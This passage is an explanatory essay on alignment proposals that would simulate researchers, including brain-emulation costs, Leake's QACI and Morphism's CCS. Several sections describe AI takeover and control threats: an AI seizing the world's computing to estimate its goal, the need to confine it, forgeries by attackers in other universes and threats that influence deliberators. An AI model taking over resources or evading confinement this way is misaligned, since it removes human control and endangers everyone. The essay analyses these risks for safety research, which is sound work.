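Suppose a project emulates 500 people for 100 years each. A century has about 3.16 × 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 operations a second the total is

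500 × 3.16 × 10^9 × 10^15 ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 operations.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, which made it the largest training run Epoch had estimated at the time. The emulation would take about three times as much computing. Models released after Grok 4 have probably used more than it did. The last column of the table assumes 10^20 operations a second, which Zanichelli and colleagues give as the theoretical capacity of xAI's Colossus cluster when it had 100,000 chips.

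| Operations a second for each person | Total for 500 people over 100 years | Time at 10^20 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2 days |
| 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6 months |
| 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^29 | 50 years |
| 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^33 | 500,000 years |

The rows with low compute estimates warrant some scepticism. Carlsmith compares his question to looking at an old steel bridge and working out how many bricks would make a bridge that does the same job. His answer covers a machine that could do a researcher's work. Copying a particular researcher is closer to reproducing that steel bridge in detail, which might take many more bricks.

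The table also assumes that the machine can keep all its chips busy. In brain models, neurons signal to each other constantly, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. Simulating researchers is meant to give them more time, but even at the faster of those speeds, a century of research would take 6,500 years.

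Lu and colleagues had no human wiring map, so they estimated the connections from medical scans, and they used very simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates of hardware needs also leave out the lasting changes at synapses that store new memories. Without those changes, simulated researchers could not remember the previous day's work and would make no progress, however long the simulation ran.

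### Scanning the brain and checking the copy

Even so, somebody with enough money could buy the computers, but not the data. To map a brain's wiring, researchers fix the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and have software trace every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes.

Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete maps of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has around 300 neurons. For the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000, researchers have finished and checked maps of a female's brain and a male's whole central nervous system. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres.

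The largest piece of human brain mapped is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The software found about 16,000 cells. When the researchers released the map, they had checked 104 of the cells, which took more than three and a half hours each. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work.

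Software will do more of the checking, and it has already cut costs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the price of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Their short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025), projects a fall towards $1 by 2030. Mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 a neuron and $86 billion at $1. Even at the lower price, 500 brains would cost $43 trillion, roughly a third of what the world economy produces in a year. Scanning five people and running a hundred copies of each would be a hundred times cheaper, but then everyone would share the blind spots of the same five people.

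Mapping mammal brains has been expensive so far mainly because people have to correct the tracing. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, quotes a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, that a full map of the mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for these corrections. Imaging a human brain would also be difficult. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that doing it within ten years would take 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

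Emulating a brain takes more than a perfect wiring map, which shows which neurons connect but little about how strongly they connect, which chemicals they use, or how they change with experience. Researchers have had a complete map of the worm for decades but still have no convincing digital worm. They have done better with the fly, and models built on its map correctly predict some of the circuits behind feeding and grooming. But nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain in which all the neurons show even their normal background activity.

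Researchers can fill some of these gaps in a small transparent animal by recording its neurons while it is alive, but they can't fill them that way in people. Surgeons have recorded about a hundred human neurons at once with a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a whole human brain at that level of detail will never be feasible. The best hope is to learn from flies and fish how a neuron's shape and chemistry determine what it does, then apply those rules to a dead human brain. This approach has some support, since one group found that the size of a synapse in a mouse's cortex reliably predicts its strength. Nobody knows how well such rules would carry over to a person.

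That makes checking the finished copy essential, but there is no good way to do it. ZAPBench, one of the most advanced tests for any vertebrate, gives a model ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons of a young zebrafish and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds. No comparable recording of a human brain exists for testing a human emulation. Friends who talked to the copy would notice if it had forgotten their names, but they might not notice that it had become slightly worse at doubting its own ideas. Such a slight fault could do a great deal of damage over a hundred years of research on a problem that the researchers have to solve correctly the first time.

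*At a Glance* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. It suggests that a coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies with more than $10 billion could emulate a human brain in a decade or more. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human brain simulation a few decades away. The field has been too optimistic before. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 with about €1 billion. Several of the original goals turned out to be harder than expected, according to an article on the State of Brain Emulation Report's website.

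Even the hopeful forecasts have emulation arriving late for CCS. Thirty years is the upper end of Morphism's guess about the time left, so an emulation that arrives then is useful only if something has delayed AGI.

### Imitating what people say

A language model can imitate people today. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions as that person. The participants filled in the same questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, because people do not always give the same answers.

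On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the imitations matched about 69% of people's answers, while the people matched about 81% of their own when they retook it. The study's headline result, that the imitations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves, is the ratio of these two figures. The imitations were less accurate at predicting how people would behave in economic games.

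That is impressive for two hours of conversation, but only part of the score comes from the interview. When the model had only basic facts such as age, sex, race and political views, it still scored 71% on the same scale, which means much of the accuracy comes from patterns in what similar people tend to say.

Imitations did worse in a harder test. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, 2025) built them from people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their imitations. Across 164 measures, the correlation between people's answers and their imitations' answers averaged about 0.2. The imitations' answers also varied less than the people's.

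Other groups have simulated societies. *Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, put between 10 and more than 1,000 language-model agents into the video game Minecraft. Agents in a small village took up jobs such as farming and guarding. Others paid tax under a written constitution, and voted to change the constitution after influential agents campaigned against the tax. A joke religion also spread from town to town. *AgentSociety* (Piao and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 10,000 agents and about five million interactions to study political polarisation and the response to a hurricane.

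These only superficially resemble the civilisation on the empty Earth, because the models had been trained on a vast amount of text about villages, taxes and religions before they created any in simulation. A simulated society that repeats what real societies have written about themselves may be useful for trying out a policy, but CCS depends on its civilisation discovering something that no society has written down.

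The same problem affects the imitation of a single researcher. A survey offers a few possible answers, all of which other people have already given, but research is valuable when it produces something nobody could have predicted from the researcher's earlier remarks. Neither two hours of conversation with Soares nor everything he has published contains the theorem he might prove after ten years' work. Zanichelli and colleagues make a similar point about a model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would remember it or say that it could not.

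Suppose a model trained only on texts from before 2020 was told to imitate a particular researcher and reached that researcher's 2023 results. This would be remarkable, but the model's own ability might explain it entirely. Telling a weak model that it is Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't make it more capable, and a strong model might have reached the same results under any name. If so, the project is using AI agents to do alignment research, and people's reasons for trusting Yudkowsky's judgement or motives no longer apply.

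Imitation takes little computation. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce it. Five hundred imitations, each producing four words a second nonstop for a century, would need about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thousandth of the emulation estimate.

### What the simulators would owe them

A copy accurate enough to do Soares's research may also be able to suffer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that if two beings work in the same way and have the same conscious experience, it makes no moral difference whether they are made of neurons or silicon. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computer "mind crime". His main worry is an AI that creates huge numbers of conscious simulated people to study human psychology and then destroys them. Yudkowsky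 uses the term similarly.

With a steady population of 100 million and an average lifespan of 70 years, CCS would create about 14 billion people in ten thousand years. Some of them would be ill, grieving or afraid. The applicant may also go through several failed civilisations before one succeeds. The report of a failed run might be a few snapshots of an empty landing site, even though a famine could have killed everyone there.

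Some philosophers would reply that the simulated people feel nothing. John Searle pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and he thought that a simulated mind is likewise not a real mind. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system, think that an ordinary computer would not be conscious whatever program it ran. They could be right, but the storm comparison doesn't settle the question, because a simulated calculator really does add, and a mind may be more like a calculator than a storm. Anyone who builds simulated people on the assumption that they feel nothing exposes those people to harm if the assumption is wrong.

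Another reply is that most of the simulated people would be glad to exist, as most real people seem to be. That may well be true, and parents don't ask their children's permission to create them either. But parents don't usually have a child to obtain research, or plan to end the child's world when the research is done.

Morphism's computer halts when it finds the output flag, which ends the lives of everyone then alive in the simulation. This, at least, is avoidable. With unlimited computing, the applicant could read the message and let the simulation continue. A project with ordinary computers would have to pay for every further year, so it should decide who will pay before it starts the simulation. It could also store its emulations to restart later, which is better than deleting them, provided somebody does restart them.

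Consent is harder, because Morphism's secrecy rule stops the applicant from asking the founders. The copies would remember walking into a building in the twenty-first century and would come out on another Earth, unable to reach anyone they had left behind. They would learn what had happened from a sealed letter, without having been asked beforehand.

A brain emulation project could ask people for their consent before copying them. The scanning methods described above work on dead brains, so a volunteer would be giving up their body as well as agreeing to the work, unless they waited to die of something else. The copy might also disagree with the original. Someone who readily volunteers for a century of alignment research could feel differently in the fortieth year, and it seems wrong to hold the copy to a promise that it remembers making but now wants to take back. The copy would need a way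 to stop, which the project could not easily offer if it had only five people to copy.

The early attempts may do the most harm, because researchers will probably produce damaged emulations before healthy ones, and the damaged ones might be in pain or confused and unable to report it. Anders Sandberg, in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), recommends assuming that an emulation could have whatever mental properties the original has, and treating it accordingly. This would apply to emulated mice as well.

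If CCS were likely to work, the risk that eight billion real people would otherwise die would be a serious argument for excusing all this, even though the simulated people might outnumber the real ones. The argument is much weaker if CCS is unlikely to work, and weaker still for the tenth attempt after nine civilisations have failed.

In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested a safeguard against accidental mind crime, a test that a program would pass only if it was certainly not a person. An AI could then run only programs that passed. The test is no use to someone who is simulating people on purpose, but it might matter a great deal for the real-life version of CCS. If the AI estimated what the civilisation would have written by imagining the founders in enough detail, it could create them by accident.

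## Using the simulated people to define the AI's goal

In the real-life version of CCS, the AI only estimates what the simulated people would answer, so the plan needs almost none of the computing described in the last section. The AI's makers don't have to scan anybody's brain either, but they have to define exactly which people they mean. Morphism wrote little about how to do this. Most of the detailed work is in older proposals, especially Tamsin Leake's QACI.

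### Leaving the goal to somebody else's judgement

A woman writing her will could leave her money to whichever hospital her sister would choose after studying them all for a year. The will is complete as soon as she signs it, even though it doesn't name a hospital. If the sister dies before choosing, the executor can still make a decent guess at her choice from the sister's letters and her friends' memories.

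Indirect normativity sets an AI's goal in much the same way. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* writes this as a utility function:

U(w) = the score I would give the world w after ideal reflection.

An AI with this goal picks the action with the highest expected U. Philosophers disagree about how to work out what would happen if the AI took a given action. The Arbital entry argues that people could leave that problem to the AI too.

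In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) wrote down what he believed was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it wouldn't obviously lead to disaster if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

His definition has two parts, a mathematical model of one person's brain and an environment for that person to think in. The environment contains a computer of practically unlimited power, which the person can use to run experiments, consult copies of themselves or simulate a society of researchers. After deliberating for as long as they like, they return a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The AI's actions can affect the result of this fixed calculation because the person can use the computer to work out what the AI does in the real world, and will return a higher number if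 they approve.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that this sort of proposal only postpones the problem. It does, and Christiano defended postponing it. People facing a catastrophe have good reason to leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

Here too, the AI would only estimate the result. Leake illustrates this with a boy called Shinji, asking whether he is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. An exact answer would require computing the history of the universe up to that moment, but anyone who knows Shinji would guess his father. An AI could make such guesses too, and ask people when it got stuck.

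### The insulated goal-program

In 2022 Leake proposed giving an AI the goal of running a particular program. The program would take no input from the AI and might contain simulated researchers or an entire virtual world. Leake called it insulated because the AI would gain nothing by altering it. People could therefore design the program without having to defend it against a superintelligence.

The AI would turn everything it could reach, including the Earth, into computers for running the program. Leake accepted this and hoped that people, or at least their values, would survive inside the program. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, pointed out that somebody would also have to stop the inhabitants from building an unaligned AI there.

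QACI keeps the insulation without sacrificing the planet. The people who deliberate still receive nothing from the AI, but QACI uses their answer to score an action in the real world.

### QACI step by step

QACI stands for question-answer counterfactual interval, and *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* gives its pronunciation as "quashy". The plan runs as follows.

1. A computer generates a large file of random bits. Leake calls a string of bits like this a "blob", and calls this one the question.
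2. A person opens the file. In reality it contains noise, so there is nothing to answer. But the person has resolved that if it ever contains a real question, they will spend about a week on it and save an answer in a recognisable form.
3. The project later launches the AI. Its goal refers to an imaginary history in which the file contained something else when the person opened it.
4. In that history, the file contains a request such as "return a good scoring of actions", with blank space filling the rest.
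5. The person answers with a mathematical expression. It can be a finished scoring function, or it can put a new question into the file, together with the person's notes. The same person then opens the file in the same week and carries on from the notes.
6. Eventually somebody in this chain returns a finished function, which gives every available action a score between 0 and 1.
7. The AI outputs the single action that it expects to score highest, then halts. The action could be a command for an ordinary Linux computer.

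A century of work would take about 5,200 calls. If one person in a thousand failed to answer, perhaps because of an accident, a single chain of that length would have about a 0.5% chance of finishing. Leake proposes a graph of calls in which several copies work on each step and later copies ignore missing or garbled answers. With three copies at each step and independent accidents, the chance of losing any step in the century falls to about five in a million. This doesn't protect against mistakes that all the copies share.

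Leake expects the one action to build and launch a better AI. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* similarly argues that a single decision is enough, because the AI can decide to run itself again with different inputs. The past person might also be able to settle technical questions about how the AI should make decisions, which would leave the AI's designers fewer to solve in advance.

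The AI's only goal is the score, and Leake says that if it could, it would take over the world to get more computing power for estimating the score. The operators therefore have to confine it so well that it can affect the world only through the action it chooses. A commenter under Leake's dialogue said that an AI with so many constraints would probably need to be strongly superintelligent before it worked. The commenter wanted an AI whose abilities people could increase gradually, just far enough to save the world.

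### Finding one file among all possible worlds

The AI's goal is defined mathematically, so it can't refer directly to "the file on Tamsin's laptop". Leake and Persson start with a universal program, which runs every possible computation, and assume that our universe is among them. They then look for the places where the file's bits appear.

There are infinitely many such places, so each needs a weight, and the weights must have a finite total. Leake and Persson make the weight of computing step *n* proportional to 1/n^2. Halving the weight at each step would also give a finite total, but it would make a universe that appears late in the computation practically impossible. The weight at step 10^60 would be 2^-(10^60), compared with about 10^-120 under the 1/n^2 rule.

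In *QACI the problem of blob location*, the search has to find the question q, the answer r and the AI G, where q causes r and r comes before G. The order matters because an AI cannot pressure somebody who answered before it existed.

Two programs do the searching. The extraction program f takes the complete state of a world, ω, and splits it into the file and everything else, τ:

f(ω) = (q, τ)

The reinsertion program g takes the same τ and a different file of the same length, q′, and builds a changed world:

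g(q′, τ) = ω′

Running f on the changed world has to find q′ there.

A toy example shows why the file has to be long. Suppose a world consists of twelve light switches, set to 0110 1011 0001, and the file is 1011. A good pair of programs reads and sets the middle four switches. A bad pair uses the first four, which are set to 0110, and flips the first, second and fourth bits whenever it reads or writes. It also reads 1011 and passes every test so far, but it changes switches that have nothing to do with the file.

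For a four-bit file, the bad pair's instructions are only slightly longer than the good pair's. For a gigabyte of random data, they would have to say which of eight billion bits to reverse, and that list would be about as long as the file. Leake and Persson therefore give longer programs less weight. In simplified form,

weight ≈ 2^-K(f,g) × closeness in time × average over q′ of [shared past ÷ running time].

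K(f,g) is the length in bits of the shortest description of both programs together. Each extra bit halves the weight, but information that both programs use counts only once. The running time penalises programs that do too much work, since with unlimited time they might invent an answer instead of finding one. The shared past is how much history the changed world has in common with the original. The search keeps only the worlds nearest in time in which the programs work, in the hope of finding the real answer before some later AI fills the universe with fake ones.

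Leake and Persson add two large bundles of data, one from before the question and one from after it, to show the AI which world they mean. The bundles might contain Wikipedia, a copy of a language model and an explanation of QACI. The person's answer also carries a long signature, because a short answer such as "yes" would turn up everywhere. The signature must be something that people can compute but the AI can't, however clever it is. They suggest using a calculation that needs a quantum computer and restricting the AI to ordinary computers. It's hard to see how anyone could be sure that a superintelligence wouldn't find a shortcut.

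The last step combines all the places that the search finds:

Score(a) = Σ weight(h) × S_h(a)

Here *h* is one hypothesis about the universe and where the file is in it, and S_h is the scoring function that people there would return. Suppose the right room gets 70% of the weight, random places get 20% and a forger gets 10%. If these sources score an action at 0.9, 0.5 and 0, its weighted average is 0.73. If they score the forger's favourite action at 0, 0.5 and 1, its average is 0.20.

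Leake hopes that accidental matches will act as noise like this, favouring no particular action. But forgeries all favour the same action. If the forger had 60% of the weight and the right room had 20%, the good action would get 0.28 and the forger's would get 0.70.

### The metal flag

CCS marks its people with a visible object instead of a file. The search in *Counterfactual Civilization Simulation Version 1.0* starts from quarks, identifies protons and neutrons, groups them into atoms and counts the atoms of each element in a tile-sized region. It then measures how far the region is from being the chromium or zirconium tile that belongs there:

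distance = Σ |measured density − expected density| ÷ standard deviation

The sum runs over all 118 elements. The applicant measures a batch of real tiles to get the expected densities and standard deviations, so an impurity that naturally varies a lot counts for less. The computer adds up the distances for all the tiles and looks for the position, time and orientation with the smallest total.

Seven hours after posting, Morphism noticed that the absolute-value signs were around the whole sum instead of around each difference. With this error, a region with chromium two standard deviations too high and iron two standard deviations too low would have had a distance of 0, the same as a perfect tile, instead of 4.

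The corrected formula still needs two repairs. Some elements will never appear in the sample tiles, so their standard deviation will be zero and the formula will divide by zero. Setting a small minimum for the standard deviation would fix that. The formula also needs a cut-off, because there will always be a smallest total, whether or not a flag exists. This hardly matters for the first flag, which the applicant knows is there. But the simulation is supposed to stop when the civilisation builds its output flag, and without a cut-off the computer might stop early because it mistook a piece of rock for the flag.

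### Accidents and forgeries

A simple calculation can test Morphism's guess that a few bytes of data would be enough for the flag. If a search covers N places that show random bits, a particular n-bit pattern turns up by accident about

N × 2^-n

times. With N = 10^50, or roughly one place for every atom in the Earth, it takes about 166 bits to bring this down to one. Larger searches need surprisingly few more.

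| Places searched | Bits for about one accidental match | Bits for a one-in-a-million chance of any |
|---|---|---|
| 10^50 (atoms in the Earth) | 166 | 186 |
| 10^80 (roughly the atoms in the observable universe) | 266 | 286 |
| 10^140 (the same atoms at 10^60 different moments) | 465 | 485 |

The 166 bits come to about 21 bytes, so an ordinary pattern of only a few bytes would be too short. A four-byte pattern has 32 bits and would turn up by accident about 2 × 10^40 times in 10^50 places.

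Morphism was right about accidents once the metals are taken into account. Suppose a fraction *p* of tile-sized spots naturally contain nearly pure chromium, and the same fraction contain nearly pure zirconium. Among N = 10^50 places, the expected number of accidental 32-tile flags is about N × p^32, which is less than one if *p* is below about 2.7%. The real fraction must be far lower, since either metal almost never occurs naturally in pure form. If *p* is one in a million, the expected number is 10^-142. The calculation treats neighbouring spots as independent, which they aren't, but a natural lump of metal would be the same all the way through, so it wouldn't alternate in the right pattern.

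A forger who has seen the pattern only needs to lay *n* tiles to copy it, whereas producing it by chance would take about 2^n tries. Making the flag ten times longer makes it ten times more work to copy, which is no obstacle to a superintelligence. A longer flag does help against a forger who has to guess the pattern. Trying every 32-bit pattern takes about four billion flags, while trying every 166-bit pattern takes about 10^50.

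But a distant forger may not have to guess. It could simulate the Earth and read the pattern from the simulation, and it could get Wikipedia or a gigabyte of random noise the same way. Leake also worries about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch. A forger could then fill a file with quantum noise and know that it matched the real one in some branch.

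Morphism thought of defending the flag against forgery by adding the distances to nearby galaxies to the formula. This would work quite well in Mayer's exercise, where the computer has a single known universe to search and nobody far away could rearrange the galaxies to match our view. It would be much weaker in the real-life version, because a forger who simulates the Earth can simulate the galaxies too.

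### Attackers in other universes

Christiano has argued that a similar attack threatens any AI that relies on the universal prior. The universal prior is a standard way of weighing every possible explanation of some data, and it halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs describe universes with simple laws where intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might want to influence AIs elsewhere, so they could produce data that match our world perfectly until some crucial moment and then serve their own purposes.

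Nobody knows the real description lengths, but suppose for illustration that our physics takes 1,000 bits to describe and the position of the file takes another 600. The attackers' physics takes 800 bits, the place where they write their data takes 200, and their choice of our world as the target takes 500. Their explanation is 100 bits shorter than the true one, so it gets about 10^30 times the weight. They have an advantage because they can write in whichever place is easiest to describe, while our file is wherever the laptop happened to be.

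Kosoy has worked on changing how an AI weighs its hypotheses, so that the true one is penalised less for having to describe where the AI is. Kosoy's PreDCA, which partly inspired QACI, also checks whether the agent that the AI has identified as its user is the intended person. Leake hopes that choosing the earliest answers will exclude many forgeries, and that the people inside QACI will work out a decision theory that deals with the rest. Leake also considers a bargaining rule that would make it harder for hostile scoring functions to gain influence through threats. But if the attackers have most of the weight, the AI may never reach the real people's decision theory.

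Morphism claimed in the application post that CCS has an advantage here because it would select one world without using the universal prior. But the procedure in the later *CCS Counterfactual Civilization Simulation* starts by finding the vessel in the output of a universal computer, which seems to bring back the same problem. The paper's comparison of CCS with QACI no longer includes the claim.

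### What it means to change the file

Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, asked Leake how QACI dealt with counterfactuals being under-defined. The phrase "if the file had been different" leaves open what else would have been different. The computer might have a second copy of the file in its memory. Another machine might have stored a checksum, a short number used to check whether a file has changed, and the person may have glanced at the original noise. The reinsertion program has to handle each of these, and the laws of physics don't determine how it should.

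Leake replied that the mathematics would always define some counterfactual, though it might be the wrong one. That didn't answer Demski's worry that the mathematics itself would be bad. Demski suggested that the AI should remain uncertain about which counterfactuals to use, and be guided by how people would want it to reason. Leake thought only accuracy mattered. Demski's suggestion seems safer, because nobody has a test to show which of two definitions is accurate.

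Even if the replacement is perfect, anyone who reads the file will realise that they are almost certainly in the imaginary history. The request "return a good scoring of actions" takes 256 bits, so a random file would start with it about once in 10^77 tries. Leake expects some people to understand their situation well enough to keep working, and claims to be one of them.

CCS's definition states the starting conditions, and the laws of physics determine what follows, so CCS doesn't need to replace anything in a history that has already happened, though this helps only if the physics is correct.

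### Guessing too late to be careful

An AI that will eventually understand its goal could do terrible damage before then. In one of Leake's illustrations, the AI takes over the world to get the computing power and information it needs for a better estimate. A commenter asked why anyone should expect it to be careful during the takeover. Leake answered that the AI would know its goal came from a person, and could guess that this person probably disliked destruction.

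Suppose the AI gives a 60% chance that people would approve of covering a desert with computers, which would score 1, and a 40% chance that they would hate it, which would score 0. Building now has an expected score of 0.6. If the AI can instead spend a year finding out, losing 1% of the value, it will wait, because building only if people approve and leaving the desert alone if they don't has an expected score of 0.99. But if it wrongly starts out 99.9% sure that they would approve, building now has an expected score of 0.999, so it will build without finding out.

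So Leake's answer works only if the AI's early guesses are good enough for it to judge how much it doesn't know. Leake accepted that QACI might produce an AI that only eventually became aligned. Another commenter pointed out that an AI unable to identify its goal with any confidence might instead do nothing forever.

Christiano came to share part of this worry. He doubted that an AI able to gain power would necessarily be able to reason about such an abstract definition. He later sketched another goal, based on predictions that should be easier for the AI because they concern real people living under its protection. These people could pass decisions on to their slightly later selves. Wei Dai, who has discussed these proposals with Christiano since 2012, replied that this chain of delegation might lead into futures to which the AI assigned very low probability, where it would have no practical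 reason to be good at predicting people.

### Influence without contact

Putting the person in the past stops the AI from lying to them, but it may not stop all influence. Dai pointed out in 2012 that the modelled person can think about the AI, and the AI can predict what they will think. Suppose the person expects the AI to do something dreadful unless they return a goal that is very easy to achieve. An AI that foresees this has a reason to be the sort of AI that would carry out the threat, so it could influence the person without sending a message back in time. Dai thought this was a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

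*an argument against indirect normativity* raised a related problem, though its author would not explain it in public. The argument combines Christiano's proposal with a "basilisk", LessWrong's name for an idea that is dangerous just to think about, typically a threat from an AI that might exist one day. One commenter agreed that this was a weakness.

Vladimir Nesov, who had favoured a similar scheme, answered Dai that the deliberating program should take no input from the AI and should not run a copy of it. QACI follows the first part of this advice. Its designers choose the opening question, so the AI cannot substitute a more persuasive one. But nobody can stop an alignment researcher from thinking about the AI during a week spent designing its goal, so the researcher has to be determined to ignore threats.

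The modelled world could also contain a different AI. The person in QACI works on the modern Earth, where somebody might launch an unaligned superintelligence during the week, and that AI could write the answer instead of the person. Leake lists this problem as unsolved.

### Whether reflection ends in a utility function

Nesov doubted that people have a final goal for an AI to find. Reflection might never reach a conclusion, or it might produce a series of improving approximations, each reliable only in situations people can judge. An AI that maximised one of these approximations as hard as it could would soon create situations people can't judge. Nesov preferred a mild optimiser, an AI that holds back where it can't tell whether its goal still makes sense.

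Christiano's reply to this sort of doubt is to let people deliberate until their views are settled enough, without assuming what they will conclude. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI* liked this neutrality, but worried that people's basic principles leave much of their moral views undetermined, so that a lot depends on their surroundings and which opinions bring them status. If so, deliberating for a week alone with a file might lead to quite different goals from deliberating for ten thousand years on an empty Earth.

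QACI can avoid some of this difficulty, because the person only has to score actions for one decision. They could give the top score to launching a mild optimiser and low scores to everything else. They would still have to define a mild optimiser exactly, because the AI will look for whatever action scores highest, including one that meets the definition only through a loophole.

In *quila's shortform*, quila suspects that skipping the deliberation and writing down a limited task, such as shutting every AI laboratory, could be harder, because somebody would have to define a GPU, a laboratory and a shutdown mathematically. QACI has to define one file and what counts as changing it. This favours QACI, though perhaps not decisively, since the person in the room would have to write those same definitions if they decided on the same task.

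### CCS against QACI

Morphism compared the two proposals directly.

| | QACI | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| What people have to specify | What it means to replace the file | Physics good enough to run an Earth with people on it for billions of years |
| How often people deliberate | Many times, in a complicated graph | Once |
| Danger from other AIs | The modelled world is already building them | The founders can wait as long as they like |
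| Getting the answer out | Easy, because it is a file on a computer | Harder, though the method for finding the vessel might work again |

Morphism's case for the safety of CCS rests mostly on the second and third rows. A single deliberation has fewer handovers at which a harmful idea could spread from one person's notes to the next person's, and an empty planet has no rival laboratories. These are advantages over a chain of one-week calls, but they come after the hardest part. If the AI finds a forged vessel or runs the solar system backwards incorrectly, it will never reach the civilisation.

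QACI is further along, because Leake and Persson have written out most of its mathematics. But Leake claimed no special qualification for this work and said that hardly anyone else was willing to do it. Most of the work dates from 2023. Leake's list of what remains unfinished includes confining the AI, as well as the problems with forgery and with AIs inside the modelled week.

There is little sign that anyone has filled these gaps since, but the broader need remains. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, lists "something to align to" among the ingredients of its research plan. It means a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good an AI's outputs are, or perhaps how good states of the world are. ARC would accept a function that is slow and impractical.

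## Whether the simulated researchers would find the answer

Both versions of CCS assume that the founders or their descendants would work out how to align an AI, which nobody yet knows how to do. Perfect physics and an unforgeable flag would not guarantee this. The problem may be too hard for people of our intelligence, or the simulated researchers may lack something other than time. Even if they succeed, they may by then want a different future from the one we would want.

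### Whether there is an answer to find

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, partly on the basis of results from computer science. Deciding whether a neural network has some exactly stated alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in all cases. For AIs that can run any program, the question is undecidable, which means no method always gives the right answer, however long it runs.

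These are worst-case results, as Großmann acknowledges, and the founders can avoid the worst case. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, but programmers still write programs they can prove will stop. The founders need only one design they understand well enough to prove things about, and they can throw away the rest. The results do mean that the founders cannot build just any powerful AI and then rely on a universal test to check whether it is aligned.

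Großmann also argues that alignment has no fixed target. People disagree and change their minds, and an AI that talks to them every day may influence how their views change. If it gradually makes them more comfortable with leaving decisions to AIs, they will approve later AIs that they would have rejected at the start. This is a serious objection to the real-life version of CCS, where the civilisation has to score every possible world. A pivotal act needs much less agreement, since most people want to survive whatever else they value.

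The problem may still be too hard. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) considers the possibility that no amount of work at the level of the best human experts would be enough. People could then either never build superintelligence or look for ways to enhance the researchers, such as brain emulation. Morphism's founders have ordinary brains, and nothing in the plan makes their descendants more intelligent. The descendants might enhance themselves with a few thousand years of genetics, but that is another way they could stop resembling us.

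### What the extra time is worth

CCS gives more time to a society but not to any individual researcher. Suppose 500 founders land and the population doubles every 25 years, which is very fast. It reaches 8 million after 350 years and 100 million after about 440. Making modern computer chips takes a huge network of specialised suppliers, so the civilisation might need most of that time to replace the founders' computers, which would have broken down centuries earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares would each get one lifetime and would probably spend a good part of it farming and teaching. The people who finished the work would be born at least a dozen generations later.

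How much those generations could achieve depends on how they check their work. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research. One tries to raise a measurable score, another, "normal science", relies on experiments and proofs, and conceptual research relies mostly on people thinking about whether an argument is right. Alignment includes all three. People have a good record in normal science and a much weaker one in conceptual fields such as philosophy, where some disputes have lasted more than two thousand years.

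*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the history of physics to show how alignment differs. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists can recover from mistakes like this because a later experiment usually exposes them. In alignment, the decisive experiment is to run a powerful AI and see what it does, and a mistake could kill everyone before anyone had time to correct it.

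If the simulated researchers run a misaligned AI, their civilisation may end, just as ours might, and only the applicant outside the simulation can try again. The applicant also has to recognise that the run has failed, which could be difficult if the AI sends a convincing message. So a few extra centuries would help a lot with mathematics and experiments on weak AIs, but perhaps not much with the arguments that connect those results to a superintelligence.

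### A week at a time

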